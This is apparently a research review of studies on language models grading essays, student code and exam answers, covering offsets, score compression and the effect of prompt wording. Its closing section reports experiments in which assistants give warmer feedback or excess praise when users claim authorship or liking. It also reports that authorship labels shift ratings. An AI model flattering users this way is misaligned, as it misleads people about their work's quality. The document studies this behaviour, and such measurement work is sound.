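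Karjus and colleagues tried to correct the leniency with a second prompt for grade 12, in which they instructed GPT-4.1 more firmly not to be lenient. The offset fell only from +4.68 to +4.27. Such an instruction doesn't define how good an essay has to be to earn a 2 instead of a 3, so it may give the model little guidance. The result comes from one model and one wording, and stronger wording could well have a larger effect.

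Two studies with newer models also found large differences in harshness. One of them, *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026), uses English essays from the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The spread of errors was similar across models, and they differed mainly in how harshly they marked. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were closest to neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 26B were the harshest. The essays answered only eight questions, so the ranking could change with a different exam.

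In the same study, the models agreed with an examiner more closely than the two examiners agreed with each other, but a model can do this and still make many errors. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.5 because each adds independent random error, a rater with no error would correlate with each of them at about 0.7, so a model could exceed 0.5 and still be much less accurate than that rater.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that models marking physics essays without a mark scheme were systematically harsher than human markers. Their average error ranged from 9.6 for Grok to 25.1 for Gemini. Giving the models the mark scheme reduced the error for GPT-5.2 and Claude but raised it for Grok and DeepSeek.

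### Compression at three universities

OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026) reports on a Cambridge-led project that tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays, all of which had counted towards degrees at three British universities. British universities group marks into five classes, from a First (70 and above) to a fail (below 40). Staff and students told the researchers that they care more about agreement on the class than about correlation between marks.

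The table gives results for a weighted average of the three models' ratings. The human averages and standard deviations come from the project's longer paper, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026).

| University | Essays | Human average | Human standard deviation | Same degree class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 68.0 | 8.6 | 63% | .65 |
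| Nottingham | 172 | 62.6 | 6.8 | 53% | .50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 62.5 | 11.2 | 35% | .36 |

At all three universities, every model rated the best essays too low and the weakest too high. On average, the models gave essays with a human mark of 75, a solid First, several points less, and essays with a human mark of 50 several points more. The average rating matched the human mark somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. The models were therefore least accurate for students who might get a First or might fail, who had the most at stake.

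OPRAISE also reports a compression score, which is 1 when the ratings keep the full spread of the human marks. It ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. Squared error is smallest when the ratio of the ratings' spread to the human marks' spread equals the correlation between them, which was roughly .65 at Cambridge and .50 at Nottingham. Gemini's ratings at Cambridge were less spread out than this, so they probably understated differences that Gemini had detected. Claude's at Nottingham were more spread out, so narrowing them further would have made them more accurate on average. The comparison is rough because these are rank correlations for the three models combined.

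University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, a news article about the project, attributes the models' much worse performance at Manchester Metropolitan to the range of grades, which it describes as narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. The standard deviations only partly fit this explanation, since Nottingham's marks varied less than Cambridge's. A wide range also makes it harder to guess an essay's class but usually makes essays easier to rank, and the models ranked Manchester Metropolitan's essays least accurately. The type of work may matter more. The Cambridge essays all came from invigilated exams, the Manchester Metropolitan essays were all coursework, and Nottingham's were a mixture.

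Combining the models did not remove the compression, because all three had it. They agreed with one another much more closely than with the human markers, and in over 99 percent of cases at least two of them chose the same degree class. A student who gets similar ratings from three assistants therefore can't assume the ratings are accurate, since the assistants may share an error.

### Telling the models what distribution to expect

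The project's researchers knew about compression and tried to prevent it. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 prompts for each model on 153 of the essays. A third of the prompts told the model what share of essays got each class, such as about 25 percent for a First. Another third added a warning that language models tend to compress scores towards the mean. The rest had neither. The prompts also varied in how much of the rubric they included and how they told the model to reach its mark.

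Information about the distribution reliably changed the size of the errors only for Claude. At two of the universities, the most accurate combination of model and prompt included both the distribution and the warning. At the third, the most accurate combination included neither, and the least accurate included the distribution.

For comparison, the researchers calculated that giving every essay the average mark would have produced typical errors of 7.0, 7.0 and 11.4 points at the three universities. The best combinations had typical errors of 5.8, 6.4 and 9.7 points, and the worst had errors of between 10 and 14. The improvement is probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations using the same essays they measured them on.

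For the main test, the researchers gave each model the prompt with the smallest error across the 153 essays. Each prompt stated the distribution, and GPT-5.4's also included the warning, but all three models still compressed their marks on the held-back essays.

Part of the reason may be that a model that sees one essay at a time can't use the fact that a quarter of essays get a First to work out whether this essay belongs to that quarter. If it gave more Firsts, some would go to the wrong people. The researchers also chose prompts by squared error, which favours cautious ratings over a wide spread, so a prompt that produced the right number of Firsts could have lost to one that produced too few. The chosen prompts did not remove compression, but the results don't show whether a prompt chosen for its spread would have done better.

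### Compression after allowing for luck

Each university essay had one official mark, so chance variation in the human marks exaggerates the compression there too. The two-marker check was possible for Sunkavalli's English essays because two people had scored them.

| English essay set | Result of the two-marker check |
|---|---|
| Set 1 | Compression in all 11 models |
| Set 2 | No compression |
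| Set 7 | Compression in all 11 models |
| Set 8 | The reverse: ratings too high for strong essays relative to weak ones |

On sets 1 and 7, the models' errors shifted substantially toward harshness as essay quality rose. The median shift was 0.72 points on set 1, which has a 5-point range, and 3.28 points on set 7, which has a 12-point range. On set 8, the errors shifted toward leniency by 2.04 points out of 25.

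Set 8, which consists of long narratives, is also where the best model performed best relative to the human markers. Its scores correlated at .69 with one marker's, compared with .62 between the two markers. Models may compress their scores less when they can judge the work better, but four sets are too few to establish this, and the higher correlation could just as well result from the wider spread in the essays themselves.

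The Portuguese essays show why the check matters. Without it, the models appeared to rate the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Those figures are upper limits because there was no second marker.

### Which essays gain and which lose

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) looked at what the essays that models misjudged had in common. They tested six GPT and Llama models on sets 1 and 7 of ASAP and on 1,917 essays by undergraduates writing in English as a foreign language. In all three collections, the models tended to score weak essays too high relative to strong ones.

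The researchers sorted the ASAP essays by one person's scores and measured the errors against those same scores, so regression to the mean inflates their result. Much of the pattern is still likely to be real, because these are the two sets in which the two-marker check found compression in every model.

The researchers then read the essays with the largest disagreements between human and model scores. The overrated ones were often short and underdeveloped but easy to read. Human markers gave them very low scores, while the models gave some credit for addressing the question, often noting that the argument was weak. The underrated ones were longer, well-developed essays with small mistakes. Every essay with a top human score contained at least one error that a grammar checker could find, most commonly in spelling. Human markers apparently overlooked these errors, but the models often mentioned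 them in their feedback and lowered the score.

This is a more specific explanation for compression than a general tendency to avoid extreme scores. Giving credit for an adequate attempt raises the lowest scores, and deducting points for every slip lowers the highest. If the models mark this way, telling them that spelling mistakes don't rule out a top score may help more than asking them to use the full scale. Mathew and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on reading selected essays and can't be tested with existing essay collections.

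Their result seems to conflict with OPRAISE, which found that models give higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. Differences between the human markers may explain this. Human scores for the school essays rose steeply with length, so a model whose scores rose only moderately would overrate the short ones. At the universities, human marks had almost no relation to length, so the same moderate rise would look like a bias in favour of long essays. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

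### Why studies disagree about leniency

The table gives each offset as a percentage of the range from the lowest possible mark to the highest. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Models | Task | Offset, % of scale | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seßler and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1-preview, Llama 3, Mixtral | 20 German school stories | −2 to +19 | Spread ratio 0.48 to 0.94 |
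| Burleigh and colleagues | GPT-4o | About 5,200 American school essays | Near 0 | Too many 3s and 4s, no 6s |
| Kay and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | 50 British bioscience essays | −4 to +7 | Standard deviation 1.5 to 4.5 points smaller |
| OPRAISE | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash | 761 British psychology essays | Near 0 for essays marked at about 60 | Spread ratio 0.47 to 0.82 |
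| Sunkavalli, Portuguese | 12 models | 977 practice exam essays | −19 to +3 | Present, but inflated by luck |
| Sunkavalli, English | 11 models | 1,400 American school essays | −42 to −1 | On two sets of four, reversed on one |
| Karjus and colleagues, grade 9 | Five GPT and Gemini models | 781 Estonian exam essays | −14 to +6 | – |
| Karjus and colleagues, grade 12 | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 764 Estonian exam essays | +6 to +17 | – |
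| Mathew and colleagues | Six GPT and Llama models | 5,269 school and university essays | Mostly below 0 for school essays, mixed for university ones | Present in all three collections |

Some of the offsets are lenient and others are harsh. GPT-5.1 Instant was both the harshest and the most lenient marker of the bioscience essays, depending on how the researchers presented them, so the dates are not good evidence that models have gone from lenient to harsh. Model versions do differ, and Sunkavalli found that an update can raise or lower scores.

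How harshly a model marks depends as much on the task as on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to neutral on the GCSE essays but the harshest of 11 models on the American ones. The score format can also change severity. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall score for the Portuguese essays instead of five separate ones, the models' severity shifted by up to 0.8 of a standard deviation of the human marks, with some becoming harsher and others more lenient.

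Human markers' standards also differ. The Estonian markers expected more of 18-year-olds than of 15-year-olds. A mark of 66 is ordinary for a British undergraduate essay, while the Estonian grade 12 essays averaged about half of the available points. A model that has learned the usual marks in one system will be lenient or severe in another, even if it judges the work the same way.

Compression can create an offset in either direction, depending on which essays are in the sample. Suppose an assistant moves every essay's mark halfway towards 65. A class that deserves an average of 55 will get 60, which looks like leniency, while a class that deserves 75 will get 70, which looks like severity. Something like this probably happened at Cambridge. The models' ratings agreed with the human marks only in the low 60s or below, but the human marks averaged 68, so the ratings must have been too low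 for the typical Cambridge essay.

Compression is the more consistent finding partly because imperfect judgment alone can make a model overrate weak essays and underrate strong ones. Suppose a model's ratings have the same average and spread as the human marks but a correlation with them of only 0.5. The model will typically rate an essay that the human marker puts 20 points above average only 10 points above it, and an essay 20 points below average only 10 points below. A graph of its errors by human mark would look compressed even though its ratings are as spread out as the human marks. The spread ratios in the table are better evidence that many models also use too little of the scale.

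## What studies of code and exam marking have found

Some of the largest offsets in recent studies come from marking code, and most of them are on the severe side, even though code should leave a marker less room to be lenient or severe than an essay does. Programs and exam answers have parts that are right or wrong, such as whether a script runs or a calculation gives the correct force, and essays mostly lack these.

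### Student data science projects

Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models mark up to 56 student projects that teaching assistants had also marked. For these projects, third-year statistics students choose a question, write code to download, clean and analyse a dataset, and write a paper about the findings. The models' rubric and the teaching assistants' rubric shared 22 items, worth 100 points in total.

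| Model | Offset | Average size of error | Correlation with teaching assistants' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 14.0 | .46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 13.9 | .69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 22.3 | .71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 27.7 | .68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 41.0 | .70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 41.4 | .74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 48.1 | .61 |

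Every model was harsher than the teaching assistants. GPT-6 Sol's average error was the same size as its offset, so it marked nearly every project too low. Haiku 4.5 had the smallest offset but also the lowest correlation, and its average error was more than twice its offset, so it must have marked many projects too high and others much too low. Opus 5.5 was 41 points too low on average, but its ranking of the projects was the closest to the teaching assistants' ranking. Someone choosing a model by its average mark would pick Haiku, but Opus's error is much easier to correct.

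The comparison is not quite fair to the models. They marked the student projects with a slightly changed rubric and without an execution report, the record of which scripts ran and whether the paper came out as a PDF. Several items in Alexander's main rubric earn nothing without a PDF, so a model that couldn't check for one may have withheld marks. The teaching assistants may also have been generous, but there is no second human mark to check this against.

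The missing report probably doesn't explain why some models were so much harsher than others. In Alexander's main experiment, the same seven models marked projects written by AI, this time with the report, and GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 were again the harshest. When all seven marked the same first drafts, the average marks of the harshest and most generous models differed by 28 percentage points for a typical writer, while three marks from one model for the same draft differed by only 6 points. Apart from Haiku, the models mostly agreed on the order, with correlations of .78 to .99. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to half of the submissions in its feedback rounds, so its ratings couldn't be used to tell which of those were better.

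### Two computer science exams

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on two exams with much better reference marks. The computer vision exam had 570 students and was worth 35 points, and the machine learning exam had 1,038 students and was worth about 65. Two people independently marked every student's work, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points in the first exam and 5.13 in the second. The models read the students' code but did not run it or see its output.

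With a neutral prompt to act as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant, Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 1.64 points on the vision exam and an offset of almost exactly zero. That error is measured against the average of two markers' scores, which is easier to match than a single marker's score. The model also did well in a fairer comparison with the individual markers, differing from each by about half a point less, on average, than the two markers differed from each other.

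Most of the other models had a clear offset, and its direction depended on the exam. Of the 17 open models, which anyone can download, 13 were severe on the vision exam and 15 were lenient on the machine learning exam. Compression may be part of the reason, since it makes a model severe on strong work and lenient on weak work. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models tested, gave a sample of the vision students 57 percent of the marks on average, compared with 72 percent from the human markers. It gave a sample of the machine learning students about 62 percent, compared with 48 percent from the human markers. On the vision exam, its marks had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, against 8.0 for the human averages. Two exams are too few to show that compression explains the other models' offsets, and the exams also differed in their rubrics and markers.

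### What "strict", "rigorous" and "lenient" did

Habibullah and colleagues then changed only the opening of the prompt. The "strict" version described a harsh teaching assistant and added two rules: award the minimum defensible score for any task that was incomplete, buggy or off the rubric, and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The table shows offsets for the commercial models as percentages of the available marks. Dashes mark untested combinations.

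| Model | Vision: neutral | Vision: strict | Vision: lenient | Machine learning: neutral | Machine learning: strict | Machine learning: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2 | −6 | +2 | +2 | −2 | +5 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −5 | −16 | +11 | +9 | −12 | +27 |
| GPT-5.4 | −13 | −19 | +3 | −3 | −6 | +12 |
| GPT-5.5 | −5 | −12 | +3 | +2 | −2 | +9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −9 | −14 | – | −4 | – | – |

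The "strict" prompt lowered the marks and the "lenient" prompt raised them in every case, but whether this made the marks more accurate depended on how severely the model already marked. GPT-5.4 was severe on the vision exam, so the "lenient" prompt cut its average error from 4.69 points to 2.69. On the machine learning exam, the same prompt raised the error from 4.30 points to 8.30.

The "strict" prompt affected the open models far more. Under it, 14 of the 17 had average errors of at least 8 points out of 35 on the vision exam, about three times the human markers' disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small gave practically every student a zero. Larger models did not reliably make smaller errors. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, had an average error of 21 points. When prompts asked for a "rigorous" or "exacting" marker without the two rules, only 2 of 13 models had average errors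 of at least 8 points under each prompt.

The researchers tested the sentences separately on three models to find out which words made the marking less accurate. The table gives average errors out of 35. A marker who gave everyone zero would have an average error of 26.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral Small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
| "Harsh", without either rule | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
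| "Harsh" and the minimum-score rule | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| "Harsh" and the no-partial-credit rule | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| "Harsh" and both rules | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

The adjective lowered each model's marks by less than two points, and the rules accounted for the rest of the drop. This fits the Estonian essay study, where Karjus and colleagues told GPT-4.1 more firmly not to be lenient and its average barely changed. A rule against partial credit does specify which answers should lose marks, but these models applied it far too widely. They also could not run the programs, so they had to guess which ones the rule covered.

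Some of the zeros contradicted the models' own comments. For one answer that both human markers gave 12 out of 12, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B listed credit that added up to 10 points and then entered a score of 0. The researchers read the comments on zero-scored answers from two models and found itemised credit in 20 percent of one model's and 43 percent of the other's. The cause is still open. Removing the rubric's list of part marks made the collapse slightly or considerably worse in all five models tested, which counts against the obvious explanation that the list conflicts with the rule.

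On the machine learning exam, the "strict" prompt made 7 of the 17 open models more accurate because it cancelled the leniency they had shown under the neutral prompt. The same prompt made all 17 less accurate on the vision exam. A teacher would have to measure how lenient or harsh a model is on the actual exam before knowing whether to ask it for stricter or kinder marking.

### Physics answers, plots and essays

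*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a study from Durham University, compares AI marking across several kinds of physics work. Five models marked the written work, and the three that accepted images marked the plots.

| Work | Number | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions, with the correct solution | 1,151 | .82 to .89 |
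| The same questions, without the solution | 1,151 | .72 to .85 |
| University exam questions, without the solution | 771 | .61 to .69 |
| Plots from a laboratory course | 1,400 | .84 to .91 |
| Scripts of five short essays, without a mark scheme | 55 | −.01 to .15 |

The study argues that models mark validly when a task explicitly defines a correct response. A calculation can be checked against a correct answer, and a good plot has visible features such as labelled axes and sensible units. An essay marker has to weigh argument, relevance and style, and there is no agreed way to do that.

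The results for questions and plots support this, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the questions, and students' mistakes may be harder to judge. The essay result is much weaker evidence. The five human markers barely agreed on the essays, with an average rank correlation of .05 between pairs of markers. Based on the study's estimate of their reliability, even a perfect judge of quality would correlate at only about .4 with their average marks. With 55 scripts, the margin of error on each model's correlation is about ±.25. The human marks were too noisy to establish whether the models judged these essays poorly.

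The models' marks were compressed even with explicit criteria. Their marks for the plots had a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points, compared with 21.8 for the human marks, a ratio of 0.69. If the models had moved marks toward the average only as much as their uncertainty justified, the ratio would have been about equal to the correlation between their marks and the human marks. That correlation was well above .8, so the models probably understated differences they had detected.

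Compression also appears where most answers are plainly right or wrong. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, had four models mark 1,200 short answers in which students wrote commands for a Linux computer. The models gave many zeros and full marks, but fewer than the three instructors did. The instructors, whose marks correlated at .95, gave an average of 350 zeros and 557 full marks. GPT-5.2 gave 172 zeros and 260 full marks without the instructors' rubric, and 213 and 381 with it. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the instructors, giving 327 zeros and 452 full marks when it had the rubric.

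### Whether the harsh marks are errors

When a model gives lower marks than a teaching assistant, it may have found faults that a busy person missed, as Ting and O'Briain (2026) argue in *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash mark four homework assignments by ten astronomy students. The prompt told the models to start from full marks and be generous with partial credit, but both gave most students lower marks than the human graders did. The graders were senior undergraduates with coursework of their own, and their comments were typically two or three words long.

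Comparing the marks question by question, Ting and O'Briain concluded that the humans had mostly missed real errors. For example, Claude repeatedly caught wrongly transposed matrices, an error that is easy to overlook but makes an algorithm incorrect. Gemini was less discerning and took off marks for acceptable plotting choices. Ting and O'Briain give examples but no count of how many deductions were justified.

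Ting and O'Briain report regression slopes of 1.59 for Claude and 1.42 for Gemini and interpret slopes above 1 as a sign of stringency. They describe the fitted line as lying below the line of perfect agreement where the model gives the lower mark, so the regression must predict the model's marks from the human ones. Its slope is then the correlation multiplied by the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the model's marks divided by that of the human marks. Claude's correlation was .91 (the square root of the reported 0.83), which gives a spread ratio of about 1.75, and Gemini's ratio is about 1.8. The models therefore spread the students' marks out more than the human graders did, which is the opposite of compression. If the regression had predicted the human marks from Claude's, a slope of 1.59 would have meant a spread ratio of 0.57, and Claude's marks would have been compressed.

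The evidence for severity is that the fitted line lies below the line of perfect agreement over most of the range. It is also steeper, so the gap must be widest for the weakest students. But with ten students, the margin of error is about ±0.6 on Claude's slope and ±0.9 on Gemini's, so the extra spread could be largely due to chance.

Models may instead mark work down because it omits steps or takes an unexpected approach. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found signs of both in a proof-based computer science course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate one and OpenAI's o3-mini each marked 30 students' answers to a five-part problem. The model often identified real mistakes but put them in a lower rubric category than the humans did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different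 approach from the instructor's.

Faults overlooked by busy humans can't easily explain why they and the model disagreed so much. On the last part of the problem, the two teaching assistants chose the same category for the quality of the solution 93 percent of the time, while the model agreed with each of them 33 percent of the time. If the assistants had been missing faults at random, one would often have caught what the other missed, and they would have disagreed more. They could both have missed the same faults, but more likely they saw them and thought them minor.

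The Linux exam results support the same conclusion. Without the rubric, all four models gave final grades 0.4 to 0.8 points lower than the instructors did, on a 10-point scale. With the rubric, which listed alternative solutions and the deduction for each common mistake, the gap almost disappeared for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and fell by about half for Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5. A list of the instructors' own deductions should not have narrowed the gap so much if the models had been harsher because they caught faults the instructors missed. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues also found that the models deducted marks from some answers because a file name differed from the reference solution, although the student had correctly created that file in an earlier question. The models couldn't know this because they saw each question alone.

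Some harsh marks are errors by any standard. In the Durham study, nine answers that the human markers had judged fully correct got zero from all five models, and the number rose to 12 when the models were given the correct solution. One rejected answer gave a difference in length as 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. When the models were instead given false solutions, made by changing the correct answer, for instance by a factor of ten, the average error of their combined mark rose to 32 percent of the available marks, from 13 percent with no solution and 8 percent with the correct one. The models compared answers with the supplied solution more than they checked the physics.

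A similar tendency may have made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B the harshest open model on the vision exam. Its comments often criticised students for using different variable names or a different order of layers from the reference solution. When Habibullah and colleagues removed that solution, the model's average error fell from 7.49 to 4.37 points. The same change made almost no difference on the machine learning exam.

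Both readings are right about some marks, but much of the severity seems to arise when a model finds a real fault and deducts more for it than the course would. The low mark is an error for a student who wants to predict a grade, whether or not the fault is real, but it matters little to one who wants to use the list of faults to fix the work before handing it in. It remains unclear why GPT-6 Sol marked the data science projects 48 points too low, because Alexander does not break the offsets down by rubric item.

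### Broken work that gets a high mark

Leniency has a different consequence when the work is a program, because someone may go on to use it. Alexander tested for leniency by planting one fault in each of seven copies of a good AI-written project. Every model marked every copy three times. The original averaged 95 percent.

| Planted fault | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Random numbers presented as downloaded data | 14% |
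| An adjustment missing from the statistical model, though the paper says it is there | 90% |
| A wrong main result in the headline | 92% |
| Tests that check nothing | 92% |
| The wrong source named for the data | 93% |
| A causal claim that the analysis can't support | 93% |
| A broken reference to a table | 95% |

The copy with fabricated data lost so many marks because the rubric gives the whole project zero for fabrication. Six models applied that rule, but Haiku 4.5 gave the copy 100 percent, as it did every other copy, so its small offset on the student projects is less reassuring. Opus 5.5 noticed the fabrication but gave the copy with the wrong headline the same 82 percent as the original.

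The models may have noticed the other faults and still given these marks. The results section is worth 10 of the rubric's 108 points, so a zero there would lower the total by only 9 percent. A total score across 26 items is a poor measure of whether the main finding is true. The test also used only one project, and the faults were in a data analysis rather than in ordinary software.

Without a solution to compare against, all five models in the Durham study also gave full marks to 13 wrong answers that deserved none. Most of these had sensible units and a plausible number, such as 4.2 million newtons for the force on the bottom of a swimming pool, where the correct answer was 28 million. Supplying the correct solution reduced these cases from 13 to 2, though it also made the models reject a few more right answers.

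### How this differs from essay marking

The models ranked code and exam answers more accurately than they ranked most essays. Gemini 3 Flash's totals on the vision exam had a rank correlation of .95 with the human averages, while the best figure for the British university essays was .65. Part of that gap comes from the human marks, since any competent rater will correlate better with more consistent reference marks. Two markers' totals on the vision exam correlated at .87 and the Linux instructors' marks at .95, compared with .62 to .77 for the trained markers of Sunkavalli's English essays.

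The offsets still change with the model, the exam and the prompt, so they are no easier to predict than for essays. They are easier to investigate, though, because someone can look up the correct answer when a deduction for a wrong number or a transposed matrix is disputed. Code can also be checked by running it. In Alexander's main experiment, an automatic test showed, before any model gave a mark, that 40 of the 147 first drafts failed to run from start to finish and produce a paper.

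## When the person asking is the author

In most marking studies, the prompt comes from an examiner, and someone outside the conversation wrote the work. A person who types "rate my story out of 10" tells the assistant that the author will read the rating, and may also show that they hope for a high one. If that raises the rating, an offset measured with an examiner's prompt will understate how lenient the assistant is with authors.

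Researchers call this kind of bias sycophancy. *Check My Work?* (2025), a study of AI help for students, quotes a definition in which models "tailor their responses to follow a human user's view" even when the view is wrong. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object that the word implies an attempt to win favour, but few studies ask people whether the replies seem like flattery. They suggest "agreeableness bias" as a more neutral term.

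A rating is sycophantic if the assistant would have given the same story a lower number without knowing that the user wrote it or liked it. Testing for this doesn't require knowing the assistant's motive. An assistant that gives everyone's story an 8 is lenient, but not sycophantic in this sense.

### Feedback after "I wrote this"

Sharma and colleagues introduced the standard test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They asked assistants to comment on the same work with and without a remark from the user, such as "I wrote" or "I really like". The assistants gave more favourable feedback when users said they liked the work or had written it.

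In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) reran the test on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with arguments, mathematical work and poems. GPT-4o compared the feedback the model gave with and without the remark and judged which was more positive. The table shows how often the remark made the feedback more positive, excluding ties, so 50 percent means no effect. The last column shows results when the model was instructed to put accuracy before agreement.

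| User's remark | Ordinary model | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Saying "I really like" had a bigger effect than claiming authorship, so an author who sounds proud of a story may get warmer feedback than one who only says they wrote it. Denying authorship changed little. The accuracy instruction weakened the effect when users said they liked the story, but saying they disliked it still affected the feedback almost as much as before.

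These percentages show the direction of the change but not its size. If 80 of every 100 pairs were ties, 79.5 percent would mean that "I wrote" made the feedback more positive in about 16 of the other 20 and less positive in about 4. The comments might also get warmer without the mark changing.

Most recent tests that use numbers do not measure how assistants rate a piece of work. *Pander Score* (2026), for example, measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim moves with the user's apparent opinion. Among current flagship models, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. Sycophancy therefore varies between assistants, but a model that resists a user's opinion on factual claims could still rate the user's stories generously.

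*Syco-bench*, a public set of four tests, includes one that compares a model's reaction to an idea when the user gets the credit and when someone else does. Models differed substantially on each test, but a model's result on one test poorly predicted its results on the others. A low score for agreeing with users' opinions is therefore weak evidence that a model will rate their work impartially.

*How Grok's flattery offended me*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small pilot that did record scores. The pilot put ten differently worded questions about two dialogues to three models, using a new session each time. The wording accounted for 71 to 95 percent of the variation in the models' scores, and for 33 to 56 percent in the scores of two people who took the same test. With only two dialogues, these shares depend heavily on how different the dialogues were. If both dialogues deserved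 nearly the same score, wording would account for most of the variation even if it moved the scores only slightly. The human comparison makes the result more interesting, but two people are too few to establish what is normal.

### Praise that the work doesn't deserve

An assistant can also flatter a user who has stated no opinion. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines excess praise as the praise in a response minus the praise the situation warrants. For example, "Great job!" may be warranted for a child who adds 5 and 5 but is excessive for a mathematics professor.

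They measure excess praise in three steps. First, a language model finds the praising sentences in a response and gives each an intensity from 0 to 1, and they add up the intensities. Next, a formula estimates the warranted praise from the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user. Finally, they subtract the warranted amount from the actual amount, counting any shortfall as zero. For example, if two sentences praise an answer with intensities of 0.7 and 0.4, and the answer warrants 0.5, the excess is 0.6.

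To set the formula's parameters, two of the researchers judged whether the praise in 1,000 responses was excessive. They agreed well with each other (kappa .74). Two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the framework agreed with them less (.45 on average), so whether praise counts as encouragement or flattery depends partly on who is judging.

| Model | Excessive praise, all responses | Excessive praise, moral reasoning |
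|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in only 1.3 percent of its responses on economics questions and 0.3 percent on chemistry questions. Those questions have correct answers, while a moral argument has to be judged on quality, as a story or an essay does. Part of the gap may also come from the method, because a long argument contains more to compliment than a one-line answer, and the compliments add up.

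Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguish praise for the person, the process and the result. The examples of excessive praise in their paper are all about the work, such as calling a shallow moral argument "thoughtful and well-reasoned". Such praise matters more for ratings than "you're brilliant" does, because it is a claim about quality that a rating could contradict.

But an assistant can call a story vivid and still give it a 6. The zeros that Habibullah and colleagues found beside itemised credit show that a model's comments can be badly inconsistent with its number. The praise measure also does not count shortfalls, so a model that praised too much half the time and too little the other half would still count as sycophantic, even though ratings that followed the same pattern would have no offset.

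### What an authorship label can do

An experiment on how assistants rate their own work gives better evidence that a claim about authorship can change a rating. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because they all chose from the same sentences, no model could recognise its own writing style.

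When the models rated without labels, they appeared to prefer their own selections, but this preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality and severity and excluded two models. For every quality, at least 81 percent of those two models' ratings fell on two adjacent scores, which left little room for a preference or any other difference to show.

The researchers then added labels, some of them false. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another language model's averaged about 4.5. The true source made almost no difference. All ten models gave higher ratings under the "own" label, and the gap of 0.4 points is equivalent to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Compared with the unlabelled ratings, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them.

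This shows that a few words about authorship can create an offset when the work stays the same, but a user saying "I wrote this" might not have the same effect. Training could make an assistant favour the user's work more strongly than its own, or its developer could have trained it specifically not to flatter users. The items were also lists of ingredients rather than finished stories.

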